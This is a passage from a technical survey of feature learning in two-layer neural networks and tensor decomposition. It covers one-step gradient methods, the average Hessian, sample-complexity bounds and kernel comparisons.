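The quadratic term needs a total movement whose squared length is about √m, ignoring powers of d. Along small-eigenvalue directions, the mean-square change this causes in the linear term is only about √m · (1/m) = 1/√m. Along medium-eigenvalue directions, the same movement would cause a change that grows with the width.

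Another danger with a finite training set is that the linear term can memorize the sparse part of the target, through the spiky piece described earlier, before the quadratic term can learn it.

To discourage medium-eigenvalue movement, the regularizer penalizes the mean square, over the input distribution, of the linear output from movement outside the large-eigenvalue directions. To discourage memorization, it also penalizes this output on the training inputs. Two further penalties, on the linear output from the large-eigenvalue directions and on Σⱼ|vⱼ|⁴, keep the learned function simple enough to generalize.

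With only d^k samples, one cannot tell the medium-eigenvalue directions from the small-eigenvalue ones. The penalty does not require telling them apart, because it is automatically far larger on the medium-eigenvalue directions. Computing it requires the covariance matrix, which one can estimate from unlabelled data because it depends only on the inputs and the initial weights.

Nichani and colleagues also use random signs, but only in the proof. They take weights for the quadratic term that fit the sparse part and flip their signs at random. Since nearly all directions have small eigenvalues, a sufficiently random movement lies almost entirely in those directions. Adding weights that fit the dense part through the linear term gives a solution with low loss and low penalties. Training uses the full network, without deleting anything.

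The widths in this theorem are far larger than those of any real network. One step requires at least d^{10k} neurons, which is 10⁹⁰ in the standard example.

In experiments with d = 100, 1,000 samples and 10,000 neurons, Nichani and colleagues trained the sum of the linear and quadratic terms on x₁ − 1 + (β·x)². Every run fitted the training set almost perfectly. The test error stayed near 0.6 with no penalty against memorization or a very weak one, and fell to about 0.2 with a strong one. They left out the penalty on medium-eigenvalue directions and suspect, without proof, that the noise in training has the same effect.

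They also trained standard two-layer networks by plain gradient descent on a dense quadratic plus a sparse cubic. The number of samples needed to bring the test loss below 0.1 grew roughly as d², the best possible rate. Ordinary training therefore seems able to learn such targets without the regularizer, at least at degree 3.

### From networks to tensors

A related line of work removes the data altogether and asks how many neurons gradient descent needs. The link is an identity for Gaussian inputs, which Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) use in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*. Suppose the target is itself a sum of neurons with the same activation as the network. The test error then splits by Hermite degree into

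Σₖ αₖ² ‖Tₖ − Tₖ*‖²,

where αₖ is the activation's Hermite coefficient and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Tₖ is a weighted sum of the k-th tensor powers of the network's normalized weight vectors, and Tₖ* is the corresponding tensor of the target. The identity rests on the formula used earlier for weak recovery, in which an overlap ρ contributes ρ^k at degree k.

Tensor decomposition takes a single degree l and minimizes

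‖Σᵢ cᵢuᵢ^{⊗l} − T*‖²

over m components, where u^{⊗l} is the l-th tensor power of u. A component plays the part of a neuron, so m corresponds to width. The algorithm sees every entry of T* exactly. There are no sampled inputs and there is no test error, so the results concern width and optimization, and they say nothing about sample size. Once one sees the tensor only through noisy copies, sample size matters again. For a single power of order l, the best known polynomial-time methods need about d^{l/2} copies, as Ding, Lin and Fang (2026) recall in *Mild Over-Parameterization Benefits Asymmetric Tensor PCA*, although order d copies contain enough information.

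### Fitting a low-rank tensor with few components

*Beyond Lazy Training for Over-parameterized Tensor Decomposition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) first works out how many components lazy training needs. If uᵢ moves by a small vector δᵢ, then uᵢ^{⊗l} changes to first order by a tensor that is linear in δᵢ. With m components, these changes span at most dm dimensions. The space of symmetric tensors of order l has about d^l/l! dimensions, and the tensor power of a random vector has a comparable expected share in nearly all of them. Lazy training therefore needs on the order of d^{l−1} components even for a tensor of rank one. For l = 4 and d = 1000, the dimension count alone requires about 42 million components, although 1000 numbers are enough to specify the rank-one tensor.

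Their modified gradient descent fits any tensor of rank r, scaled to norm 1, to within ε using on the order of

(r^{2.5l}/ε⁵) log(d/ε)

components. The true vectors need not be independent. The dimension now enters only through a logarithm, though the number of gradient steps is still polynomial in d. At moderate d the bound can be worse than the lazy one. With l = 4, r = 2, d = 1000 and ε = 0.1, it gives nearly a billion components before constants. The gain appears as d grows with the rank and accuracy fixed. Nor is gradient descent the most economical method, since spectral algorithms can manage with about r^{l−1} components. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether gradient descent could use low rank at all.

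It can because the error T − T* lies almost entirely in the span S of the r true vectors. A new random component in d dimensions has a correlation of only about d^{−l/2} with the error, or one in a million for l = 4 and d = 1000. But the component's projection onto S, rescaled to length 1, has a correlation of about r^{−l/2}, or 1/4 for r = 2. If the sign of the correlation is right, this projection grows exponentially, while the part outside S does not grow. The projection takes time proportional to log(d/ε) to grow from its tiny initial size to a useful one.

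Several modifications make this work:

- **Small starting values.** Large initial components lead to lazy training.
- **Rescaled components.** Near zero the plain objective is too flat for small components to grow quickly. Dividing uᵢ^{⊗l} by |uᵢ|^{l−2} makes each component's contribution scale like |uᵢ|², which allows exponential growth.
- **A temporary boost.** At first only a fraction √(r/d) of a component's length lies in S. An extra factor compensates for this, and the algorithm removes it once the component has grown past a threshold.
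- **A penalty on Σᵢ|uᵢ|²**, which keeps the components bounded.
- **Restarts.** For l ≥ 3 the plain objective has bad local minima. At the beginning of each round of training, the algorithm replaces the shortest component by a new random one.

The exponent 2.5l comes from the restarts. While the error exceeds ε, each round has at least a 1/6 chance of lowering the objective by about ε⁴/(r^{2l} log(d/ε)). Discarding a component can raise the objective by about 1/(λm), where λ, the strength of the penalty, is about ε/r^{l/2}. For the decrease to outweigh the increase, m has to be about r^{2l+l/2} log(d/ε)/ε⁵.

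### Components found one after another

Wang and colleagues show that the fitted tensor ends up close to T*, but not that its components match the true ones. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2021) prove that the components match in *Understanding Deflation Process in Over-parametrized Tensor Decomposition*, for order-4 tensors Σᵢ aᵢeᵢ^{⊗4} with perpendicular unit vectors eᵢ and positive coefficients aᵢ. Deflation is a classical method that finds the largest component, subtracts it and repeats on the remainder. In their simulations, gradient descent from a very small initialization behaved much like deflation, even though it has no explicit subtraction step. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped whenever the model fitted another component.

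While the fitted tensor is still negligible, the squared i-th coordinate of a component w grows at the relative rate

8aᵢw̄ᵢ² − 4Σⱼ aⱼw̄ⱼ⁴,

where w̄ is w scaled to length 1. The second sum is the same for every coordinate, so the coordinate with the largest aᵢw̄ᵢ² pulls ahead and w turns towards eᵢ. It then lengthens until it accounts for aᵢeᵢ^{⊗4}, which removes that piece from the error. The remaining small components respond to what is left. The time needed is inversely proportional to aᵢ, so larger components generally come first, and components of similar size may appear together.

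The theorem requires a width polynomial in d and two modifications to training. The first restarts the components that are still short, which makes the rounds of training nearly independent. The second adds a small penalty on the weights, which leaves each true component slightly underfitted, and the remaining error keeps aligning the fitted components with it. The result does not extend to general tensors, where Ge and colleagues observed that two large components pointing the same way can split into different directions.

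Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*, have since removed the modifications. Their result also assumes perpendicular components, but it covers any order from 3 up. They study ordinary gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in the limit where the initial weights shrink to zero. Each component of their model is a product of separate vectors, one per index of the tensor.

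Each pair of a model component and a true component has a time at which it would become large if nothing else were present. This time depends on the random starting values and is inversely proportional to the size of the true component. The model learns the pairs in order of these times, skipping any pair in which either component is already matched. It can therefore learn a small true component before a large one if the starting values favor the small one, and a model with fewer components than the target may not learn the largest ones. A model with at least as many components as the target eventually learns all of the true components.

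Zhou and colleagues show that two-layer networks also learn in stages when trained on sampled Gaussian inputs, starting from weights of ordinary size. Their target is a sum of neurons with perpendicular directions and an even activation. A slightly modified gradient flow first learns the mean, then the hidden subspace from the degree-2 component, and finally the individual directions from the components of degree 4 and above. Their result requires slightly more than d³ samples, which they do not consider optimal. Plain gradient descent went through the same stages in a run with d = 100, 20 hidden directions and 50,000 samples.

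## How one gradient step finds the hidden directions

The methods of the last section learn low-rank structure over many steps. Damian and colleagues learn it with a single gradient step on the hidden weights, using about d² samples whatever the degree of the polynomial. As before, the inputs are Gaussian and the target is a polynomial of degree p with r hidden directions. The standard example is f(x) = x₁²x₂²/3, scaled to mean square 1.

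### The procedure

The network has two layers, ReLU activations and biases, and training goes as follows.

1. **Start from zero output.** The neurons come in pairs with the same random hidden weights and opposite output weights, +1 and −1. Each pair cancels, so the network outputs 0 on every input. All biases are zero.
2. **Remove the constant and linear parts of the labels.** The average of y estimates the constant part, and the average of yx estimates the coefficients of the linear part. Training uses what is left after subtracting both.
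3. **Take one large gradient step on the hidden weights.** The step size is of order √d. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights at each step, is set so that it exactly erases the initial weights. Each neuron's new weight vector is then a multiple of its own gradient.
4. **Draw new biases** from a standard Gaussian.
5. **Freeze the hidden layer and train the output weights** by gradient descent with weight decay. The final predictor adds the constant and linear parts back.

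Everything specific to the target enters the hidden layer in step 3.

### What the gradient contains

Since the network outputs zero, its error on an input x is just −f(x), and no neuron influences another neuron's gradient. With unlimited data, the gradient for a neuron with hidden weights w and output weight a is

−2a E[f(x) x 1(w·x > 0)].

The derivative of ReLU at w·x is the indicator 1(w·x > 0), which equals 1 if w·x is positive and 0 otherwise. It depends only on the direction of w, so let w have length 1.

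For Gaussian inputs, integration by parts turns a factor x into a derivative: E[x F(x)] = E[∇F(x)]. Applying this to F(x) = f(x) 1(w·x > 0) gives

E[f(x) x 1(w·x > 0)] = E[∇f(x) 1(w·x > 0)] + cw,

where c is the average of f over the hyperplane w·x = 0, divided by √(2π). The Hermite expansion of the indicator begins

1(w·x > 0) = 1/2 + (w·x)/√(2π) + terms of degree 3 and higher.

The 1/2 contributes half the average gradient of f, which is the linear part of the target and which step 2 has removed. The next term contributes E[(w·x)∇f(x)]/√(2π). A second integration by parts turns this into

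Hw/√(2π), with H = E[∇²f(x)].

H is the average Hessian of the target, the d × d matrix of its average second derivatives. The target changes only along the hidden directions, so its second derivatives are zero in every other direction, and Hw lies in the hidden subspace for every w. Up to smaller terms, the gradient step therefore replaces each random weight vector with a vector in the hidden subspace.

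The leading term has length of order d^{−1/2}, like the overlap of a random unit vector with a fixed direction. The degree-3 term contains three copies of w and has order d^{−3/2}. The constant c is small because w is almost perpendicular to the hidden subspace. The average of f over the hyperplane then differs by order √r/d from its overall average, which is zero after step 2.

In the standard example, the first two diagonal entries of H are 2/3 and all other entries are zero. A neuron that starts with weights (w₁, w₂, …, w₁₀₀₀) therefore moves to a multiple of (w₁, w₂, 0, …, 0). At d = 1000, the vector Hw/√(2π) typically has length 0.012, and cw has length 0.0003.

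### Why the step needs about d² samples

Training on n samples replaces the expectation with an average over the sample. The difference is a random vector of length about √(d/n), since each of its d coordinates is about 1/√n in size. This error is no larger than a signal of size d^{−1/2} only if n is at least of order d².

One can put numbers on this for the standard example. Without label noise, the sampling error has length about ½√(d/n), and it points almost entirely out of the hidden plane. Comparing it with the signal of 0.012 gives the overlap between a typical neuron's new weight vector and the plane:

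| Samples | Length of sampling error | Overlap with the hidden plane |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | – | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.050 | 0.23 |
| 2 million | 0.011 | 0.73 |
| 10 million | 0.005 | 0.92 |
| 100 million | 0.002 | 0.99 |

Two million samples, the figure from the theorem with all constants dropped, is about where the signal overtakes the noise.

The theorem requires n to be of order d²κ²r or more, and the factor κ²r comes from the hidden direction with the weakest signal. If λ is the smallest absolute value among the nonzero eigenvalues of H, the signal in that direction has size about λ/√d. Damian and colleagues define κ as 1/(λ√r), so √(d/n) is smaller than λ/√d exactly when n is larger than d²κ²r. In the standard example, λ is 2/3 and κ is 1.06.

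The same comparison applies to the later terms of the expansion. A term that contains the average k-th derivatives of f has size d^{−(k−1)/2}, so isolating it takes about d^k samples. Among the terms that can reveal several directions at once, the one with the second derivatives needs the fewest samples, about d². The later bound of nearly d shows that this requirement comes from the procedure, not from the problem itself.

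### From the hidden plane to the polynomial

After the step, all the neurons point into the hidden subspace, but they don't yet represent the polynomial, which requires the new biases. Without them, doubling x would double the output of every neuron, and therefore of the network, whereas it multiplies x₁²x₂² by 16.

With a bias, each neuron is a hinge, flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other. A smooth function of one variable t is a weighted sum of hinges plus a linear function, and the weight of the hinge at b is the function's second derivative there. Hinges also produce the linear function. If the sign is random and b is uniform between −1 and 1, the average of 6b·s(±t + b) is 1, and the average of ±2s(±t + b) is t, for every t between −1 and 1. This restriction on t explains the step size. The gradient has length d^{−1/2}, so a step of order √d, reduced by a logarithmic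 factor, makes the new weights as long as possible while keeping their inner products with the training inputs below 1.

Hinges along a direction v thus produce the powers (v·x)^k, and powers in enough directions produce every polynomial on the subspace. For x₁²x₂², the identity from the last section uses only the directions (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The neurons are not set to these directions in advance, but the vectors Hw spread over the whole plane, and training the output weights selects a suitable combination.

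At this stage the network is an ordinary random-features model, except that its features live in r dimensions instead of d. By the rule for fixed features, it needs about r^p samples and r^p neurons to fit degree p, where the original random features needed d^p of each. For a fixed accuracy, the theorem as a whole asks for

- on the order of d²r + dr^p samples
- on the order of r^p neurons

up to logarithmic factors and powers of κ. With d = 1000, r = 2 and p = 4, the first term of the sample size is 2,000,000 and the second is 16,000, so nearly all the data goes into finding the plane. The balance changes with r. At r = 10 and degree 4, both terms equal ten million, and for larger r the fitting costs more than the search.

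The factor d in dr^p arises because both stages use the same samples, so the frozen features depend on the data used to fit the output weights. Using fresh samples for the second stage reduces the total to d²r + r^p. Damian and colleagues think that a more careful proof would remove the factor even without fresh data. The r^p term cannot shrink much, because fitting a dense polynomial in r variables requires roughly that many samples. The hidden layer depends on the polynomial only through H, so the same features can be used for other targets on the same subspace.

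An experiment with d = 10 illustrates the difference from fixed features. The target was (h₂(u·x) + h₄(u·x))/√2, with half its mean square in degree 2 and half in degree 4, and the labels had noise of variance 1. Random features and the NTK fitted the degree-2 half and stopped at an excess error of 0.5. The one-step procedure went from an error near 1 to almost 0 without levelling off at 0.5, even with 100 neurons. Once it had found the direction from the degree-2 part, fitting the degree-4 part took little more. Ten dimensions are too few to confirm the exponent in d².

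### When the average Hessian misses a direction

The procedure finds only those directions that H reveals, so the theorem requires H to have rank r. In terms of the Hermite expansion, every hidden direction must appear in the degree-2 part of the target. A few examples show how easily a polynomial can fail this test:

| Target | Hidden directions | Rank of H |
|---|---|---|
| x₁²x₂² | 2 | 2 |
| x₁x₂ | 2 | 2 |
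| h₂(x₁) + h₄(x₂) | 2 | 1 |
| x₁²x₂ | 2 | 0 |
| h₄(x₁) | 1 | 0 |
| x₁³ | 1 | 0 |

For h₂(x₁) + h₄(x₂), every neuron moves towards the first axis, and the step does not find the second direction. For h₄(x₁), the first useful term in the gradient comes from the fourth derivatives. Isolating it in one step takes about d⁴ samples, or 10¹² at d = 1000, which is as many as a kernel needs.

Damian and colleagues describe the condition as strictly necessary because of a lower bound for the family h_p(u·x), which suggests that any training based on gradients of the squared loss needs about d^{p/2} samples. The bound shows that the condition can't be dropped for all polynomials at once, but not that every polynomial violating it is hard. At p = 4 the lower bound is only d², no more than the theorem uses, so p must be greater than 4 for the bound to show that violating the condition increases the number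 of samples needed.

For the target x₁³, the procedure discards the information it needs. The linear part, 3x₁, reveals the hidden direction, but step 2 subtracts it from the labels. The remainder is an odd function with no linear part, and for such a function the expected gradient in step 3 is exactly zero. Step 2 removes the linear part because it would otherwise add the same vector, up to the factor a, to every neuron's gradient. This vector does not shrink with d, and it would dominate the term Hw and leave all the neurons pointing along one line. A single line is enough, however, when the target has only one hidden direction, as x₁³ does.

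### The linear part alone

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, keep the linear part and study what one step can do with far less data. They let the number of samples n, the dimension d and the width m grow in fixed ratios. In this linear-width regime, kernels and random features again learn nothing beyond the linear part of the target.

Let b̂ be the average of yx over the sample, which is a noisy estimate of the target's linear part. The first gradient step approximately adds ηc₁aⱼb̂ to the weights of neuron j, where η is the step size and c₁ is the average of z·s(z) for a Gaussian z. The weights of all neurons move along the same line, and only the amount depends on j, so the step adds a rank-one matrix to the weight matrix.

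The singular values of the initial random matrix fill a continuous band. After the step the band is unchanged, but one singular value may separate from it as a spike, and the corresponding singular vector then has a positive overlap with the target's linear part. The spike appears when

ηc₁ √(F²d/n + ℓ²) > (m/d)^{1/4},

where F² is the mean square of the target and ℓ² is the part of it that comes from the linear term. Below the threshold, the top singular vector carries no information about the target.

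This works at a step size of order 1, even though each aⱼ is about 1/√m and so each neuron moves by only about 1/√m. The movements all lie along one line, so they add up in the singular value.

How good is the estimate b̂? Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, give its squared overlap with the hidden direction of a single-index target as

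ℓ²/(ℓ² + (d/n)(F² + τ²)),

where τ² is the variance of the label noise. If half the target's mean square is linear and there is no noise, 4,000 samples at d = 1000 give an overlap of 0.82. That is better than what two million samples achieve through the average Hessian in the standard example. The price is that b̂ is a single vector. For the target x₁ + x₂ + x₁²x₂², it points halfway between the two hidden axes, and for x₁²x₂² alone it is pure noise.

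*How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) shows that a number of samples proportional to d is necessary and sufficient for a single gradient step to align with the target, but only along one direction. Learning several directions in one step takes on the order of d² samples, and some directions can require d^ℓ, where ℓ is the target's leap, the largest number of new degrees that training must pick up at once.

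### Step size and nonlinear terms

A network can learn the direction and still be unable to use it. Ba and colleagues show that after one gradient step with step size of order 1, the trained features still behave like linear functions of the input plus independent noise. If the target has a linear part, the test error is lower than with the initial random features, even if no spike appears. But no fixed number of such steps can bring the error below the mean square of the target's nonlinear part. The improvement also disappears as the network becomes much wider than d.

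A step of order √m changes each neuron's weights by an amount comparable to their initial size and can break this barrier. When the activation and the link function are both the error function, an S-shaped curve, the test error falls to order d/n. When both are tanh, the test error falls below the mean square of the nonlinear part once n/d is large enough. Ba and colleagues prove this with an upper bound that is useful only when averages of the activation closely match the link function, so their result covers particular pairs of functions, not single-index targets in general.

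Between these two step sizes, the network gains nonlinear terms one at a time. After the step, neuron j receives the input wⱼ·x + ηc₁aⱼ(b̂·x). Expanding the activation in the second piece gives terms proportional to

η^k aⱼ^k (b̂·x)^k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

For each k, these terms form a rank-one matrix over the n inputs and m neurons. Since aⱼ is about 1/√m, its size is about η^k √n m^{(1−k)/2}, while the matrix of initial features has size about √n. The k-th power therefore stands out only if η^k exceeds m^{(k−1)/2}. Writing η = n^α, with m proportional to n, Moniri and colleagues find the following thresholds:

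| Exponent α | Powers of b̂·x gained | Step size at n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1 | 1 to 5.6 |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 1 and 2 | 5.6 to 10 |
| 1/3 to 3/8 | 1 to 3 | 10 to 13.3 |
| 3/8 to 2/5 | 1 to 4 | 13.3 to 15.8 |

The limiting test error is constant within each range of step sizes and jumps at the boundaries. A power is missing if the activation has no Hermite component of the same degree, as with plain ReLU at degree 3.

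In simulations with n = 1000, d = 300 and 500 neurons, a step size of n^α with α = 0.29, or about 7.4, produced the two predicted spikes. Moniri and colleagues then compared the errors on a target with a linear and a quadratic part to those on a target where noise of equal variance replaced the quadratic part. The errors agreed up to α = 1/4 and separated beyond it, as expected if the network starts to fit the quadratic part there. But at this size, the ranges of α for the third and fourth powers are so narrow that the constants the theory leaves out could easily obscure the boundaries between them.

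A larger step does not help a target without a linear part. The gain from the quadratic term is proportional to ℓ⁴ times the squared degree-2 coefficient, so it is zero when ℓ = 0. This is because all the new features are powers of b̂·x, and b̂ points in a random direction when ℓ = 0. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) computes the exact test error after one large step and finds that the network can also approximate non-polynomial functions, again along the gradient direction.

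The proofs in Ba and colleagues and Moniri and colleagues assume that the link function has bounded slope, which formally excludes polynomials of degree 2 and above. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) allows polynomial targets and confirms that, at linear width, the first step learns only one direction, and only from the linear part of the target. A second step can add further directions.

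### Correcting the features late in training

All these procedures freeze the hidden layer after the first step, so any errors from that step remain in the features. The features are also spread over the hidden subspace regardless of which directions in it matter. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2023) analyses networks whose hidden layer continues to train, but the features it tracks are still those of the initial gradient. Its general framework also covers problems such as mixtures of Gaussians.

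Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, show that a network can learn information late in training that it does not learn at the start. Their target is a small ReLU network, the teacher, whose weight vectors lie in an r-dimensional subspace and point in clearly different directions. Knowing these directions is more useful than knowing only the subspace. Frozen features that fill the subspace need about (1/ε)^{O(r)} neurons to reach a loss of ε, so greater accuracy requires a wider network.

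Training has three stages:

1. One gradient step moves the neurons into the hidden subspace, through the same product Hw as before. With enough neurons, at least one ends up within a small angle ε₀ of each teacher direction.
2. A convex problem sets the output weights, with a penalty on Σⱼ|aⱼ||wⱼ|. The penalty discourages pairs of neurons with similar directions and opposite signs, which would cancel each other, and it concentrates the weight near the teacher's directions.
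3. Gradient descent trains both layers together, in rounds, and halves the weight decay after each round.

In the third stage, once the loss is close enough to its minimum for the current weight decay, the gradient vanishes only at an optimum, so training cannot get stuck. As the weight decay goes to zero, the loss does too, and every neuron either lines up exactly with a teacher direction or shrinks to zero. The required width is about (1/ε₀)^{O(r)}, where ε₀ depends on the teacher but not on the final accuracy ε. Continuing to train the hidden layer after it has found the subspace therefore reduces the number of neurons needed.

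The first stage again requires the average Hessian to have full rank, so the late correction cannot recover a direction that the first step missed. The result does not apply directly to x₁²x₂² either, since no finite sum of ReLU neurons equals a polynomial of degree 2 or more. Zhou and Ge use exact expected gradients. They note that a polynomial number of samples would suffice, but don't give the number. They added the convex middle stage because nobody had proved that training both layers at once gets from the first step to near the solution.

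## In what sense learned features replace a fixed kernel

In the second stage of layer-wise training, the output layer fits a linear combination of fixed features, as in a lazy network. With weight decay, this stage is kernel ridge regression. Unlike the lazy network's kernel, this one depends on the data used in the first stage.

### The kernel after the first step

Suppose the gradient step has turned each random weight vector w into a multiple cHw, where H is the target's average Hessian. The features are then s(cHw·x + b) with a random bias b. Since H is symmetric, Hw·x equals w·Hx, so the kernel of a very wide network is

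K(x, x′) = E[s(c w·Hx + b) s(c w·Hx′ + b)],

averaged over w and b. This is the kernel of ordinary random features with biases, applied to Hx and Hx′ instead of x and x′. H vanishes on every direction outside the hidden subspace, so K depends on only r coordinates of each input.

In the standard example, f(x) = x₁²x₂²/3 and Hx = (2/3)(x₁, x₂, 0, …, 0). Take two inputs that agree in the first two coordinates and are independent in the other 998. Their inner product is typically about 3 percent of d, so they are almost unrelated under the initial kernel. K does not distinguish them, and f has the same value at both.

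K lacks the rotational symmetry behind the d^k bound for fixed kernels. At degree 4 and d = 1000, ignoring constants and using fresh samples for the second stage, the costs are:

| Directions the kernel depends on | Coefficients up to degree 4 | Samples for fitting | Samples for finding the directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 16 | 2 million |
| 10 | 1,001 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 100 | 4.6 million | 100 million | 100 million |
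| All 1,000 (fixed kernel) | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | None |

The number of samples needed for fitting grows like r⁴ and the number needed for the search grows like d²r, and the two are equal at r = 100. The theorem of Damian and colleagues also stops applying near that point, because it requires d to exceed r^{3/2}, up to factors of κ and logarithms. Regression with K saves samples, but it cannot fit x₃² or any other function of the remaining coordinates, however much data the second stage uses.

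With finite data, the new weight vectors also have a random part outside the hidden plane. After a step on 2 million samples, that part makes up almost half of a typical vector's squared length. It distorts the kernel less than its size suggests because it is spread over 998 directions. By a rough calculation, its contribution to the inner product of two fresh inputs is about 4 percent of the plane's contribution. The kernel therefore varies mainly along the plane well before the individual neurons line up with it.

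### Keeping the features for a new target

Damian and colleagues also prove a transfer theorem, which bounds the number of samples that a second target on the same subspace needs. They train the hidden layer on n samples of a first polynomial f, with n at least of order d²κ²r. They then keep the hidden layer and retrain only the output weights on N samples of a second polynomial g of degree p, which depends on the same directions. With probability at least 0.99, the average absolute error in excess of the label noise is at most about

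√(r^p κ^{2p}/min(m, N)) + N^{−1/4}.

The input dimension d appears only in the logarithmic factors that this expression omits. With r = 2, p = 4, κ = 1 and N = m = 10,000, the two terms are 0.04 and 0.1, whether d is a thousand or a million. The first task still needs about d²r samples, and the benefit is that this step is done only once. In the lazy regime nothing carries over, because training on f leaves the kernel unchanged, so learning g still takes about d^p samples.

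The theorem requires the average Hessian of f to have full rank but places no such condition on g. A network can therefore learn h₄(u·x) by transfer, even though the average Hessian of h₄(u·x) is zero and the one-step procedure could not find u by training on it directly.

Damian and colleagues tested a similar case with d = 10 and label noise of variance 1. They trained the hidden layer on a target with a degree-2 part along u, then retrained the output weights on h₃(u·x). With 1 or 10 samples in the first stage, the second stage learned nothing until N reached about d³ = 1,000, as expected for a kernel without prior information. With 100 or more samples in the first stage, a few samples of the new target lowered the error, which then fell quickly. As in their other experiment, ten dimensions are too few to test the exponents, but the contrast matches the theorem's prediction.

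### Selecting a degree instead of directions

A kernel can also adapt to the target without finding any direction. Yang (2026), in *Shallow Neural Networks Learn Low-Degree Spherical Polynomials with Feature Learning*, studies dense polynomials of unknown degree ℓ₀ with inputs on the unit sphere. The activation of each neuron is a weighted sum of channels, one for each degree from 0 to an upper limit L:

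τ₀P₀(x·q) + τ₁P₁(x·q) + … + τ_L P_L(x·q).

Here q is the neuron's random weight vector, which never changes, and P_ℓ is the Gegenbauer polynomial of degree ℓ, a spherical harmonic that depends on x only through its inner product with q. All neurons share the channel weights τ_ℓ.

1. **Take one gradient step on the output weights**, starting from zero, with all channels switched on.
2. **Take one gradient step on the channel weights**, also starting from zero. Up to sampling error, τ_ℓ becomes the mean square of the target's degree-ℓ part.
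3. **Select the channels.** Those with τ_ℓ above a threshold stay, with a preset weight, and the others are set to zero.
4. **Train the output weights** from zero by ordinary gradient descent, for about n/d^ℓ₀ steps.

If the selection is right, the last stage is kernel regression with the kernel P₀(x·x′) + … + P_ℓ₀(x·x′). Its rank is the number of independent harmonics up to degree ℓ₀, which is of order d^ℓ₀, and it contains no higher degrees that could fit noise. Yang proves a mean square error of order d^ℓ₀/n, which is the minimax rate, meaning that no method has a better worst case over the class of targets. For a dense target of degree ℓ₀, Yang compares this with earlier bounds:

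| Result | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Tends to zero for n well above d^ℓ₀, without a rate |
| Nichani and colleagues | √(d^ℓ₀/n) |
| Damian and colleagues, with r = d | √(d^{ℓ₀+1}/n), for the absolute error |
| Yang | d^ℓ₀/n |

Reducing the error tenfold requires ten times as much data under the last bound and a hundred times as much under the bound of Nichani and colleagues. But the entries describe different problems. With about d^k samples, the network of Nichani and colleagues also learns a sparse part of degree k + 1. To learn that part, Yang's network would have to select degree k + 1, which would require about d^{k+1} samples. The assumptions in the theorem of Damian and colleagues exclude r = d.

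Yang's rate also depends on a restriction on the target's size. Let N_ℓ be the number of independent harmonics of degree ℓ. The theorem requires the mean square of the degree-ℓ part, multiplied by N_ℓ and summed over ℓ, to be at most γ₀². At d = 1000, N₄ is about 4.2 × 10¹⁰, so if γ₀ is a constant, leaving out the degree-4 part adds at most γ₀²/(4.2 × 10¹⁰) to the error. The bound d^ℓ₀/n drops below that level only when n exceeds about d^{2ℓ₀}. With fewer samples, the theorem does not guarantee that the network has learned anything about the top degree.

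The selection step needs still more data. Its theorem requires

n > 400 (γ₀⁴/ε₀²) m_L log(4m_L/δ),

among other conditions, where m_L is the number of harmonics up to degree L, ε₀ sets the threshold and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Yang treats γ₀ and ε₀ as constants, which gives about d^L log d samples. Choosing L = 5 when the true degree is 4 then multiplies the count by about 200 at d = 1000. However, the threshold has to lie below the mean square of every degree up to ℓ₀, and the size restriction keeps the mean square at degree ℓ₀ below γ₀²/N_ℓ₀. The factor γ₀⁴/ε₀² is therefore at least of order d^{2ℓ₀}, and the condition as stated grows like d^{L+2ℓ₀} log d. This is a sufficient condition and may be far from necessary. The theorem also assumes a lower bound on the size of every coefficient up to degree ℓ₀, which excludes the standard example because x₁²x₂² has no part of degree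 1 or 3.

Yang and Li (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials*, replace the special activation with ReLU. ReLU alone misses the odd degrees from 3 up, so they add a trainable combination of the indicators 1(wⱼ·x ≥ 0), computed with the initial weights. At every step they project the vector of n training errors onto the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. They use as many eigenvectors as there are harmonics up to the target's degree k₀, which keeps the learned function in a space of that dimension.

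Their error is of order d^{k₀}/n, up to a factor log(4/δ), once n is at least of order d^{2k₀}. This makes explicit the sample size at which Yang's rate becomes informative. For degree 4 and d = 1000, that sample size is of order 10²⁴. The required width, of order (n/d^{k₀})^{12.5} d^{2.5}, is then above 10¹⁵⁰. Training changes the hidden weights, but in the proof they stay close to their initial values.

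If the degree is unknown, Yang and Li train networks for degrees L, L − 1 and so on, and stop when the training error jumps. As written, their procedure measures that error against the noiseless values of the target, which a learner with noisy labels does not have.

Choosing a degree from the data is feature learning only in the loose sense that the features depend on the target. Yang argues that it counts because the target lies in the space of polynomials of degree at most ℓ₀, the first stage identifies that space from the data, and the kernel changes accordingly. An overestimate ℓ′ would raise the number of samples needed to d^ℓ′. These points are correct, but the selected kernel is still invariant under rotation, so the lower bound for fixed kernels applies to it in full. A fixed kernel that includes all degrees already learns the parts of the target up to degree ℓ₀ from slightly more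 than d^ℓ₀ samples, even when ℓ₀ is not specified. Selecting the degree makes the error fall faster after that, much as choosing a kernel by cross-validation might.

### Reweighting the inputs of a kernel

One can also find the hidden directions without a neural network. If f depends only on a few directions, its gradient lies in their span, and so does the range of its average gradient outer product, E[∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ]. Since f is unknown, one can fit a predictor f̂ by kernel ridge regression and average ∇f̂(x)∇f̂(x)ᵀ over the training inputs instead. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) show in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that this can recover the directions even when f̂ predicts poorly.

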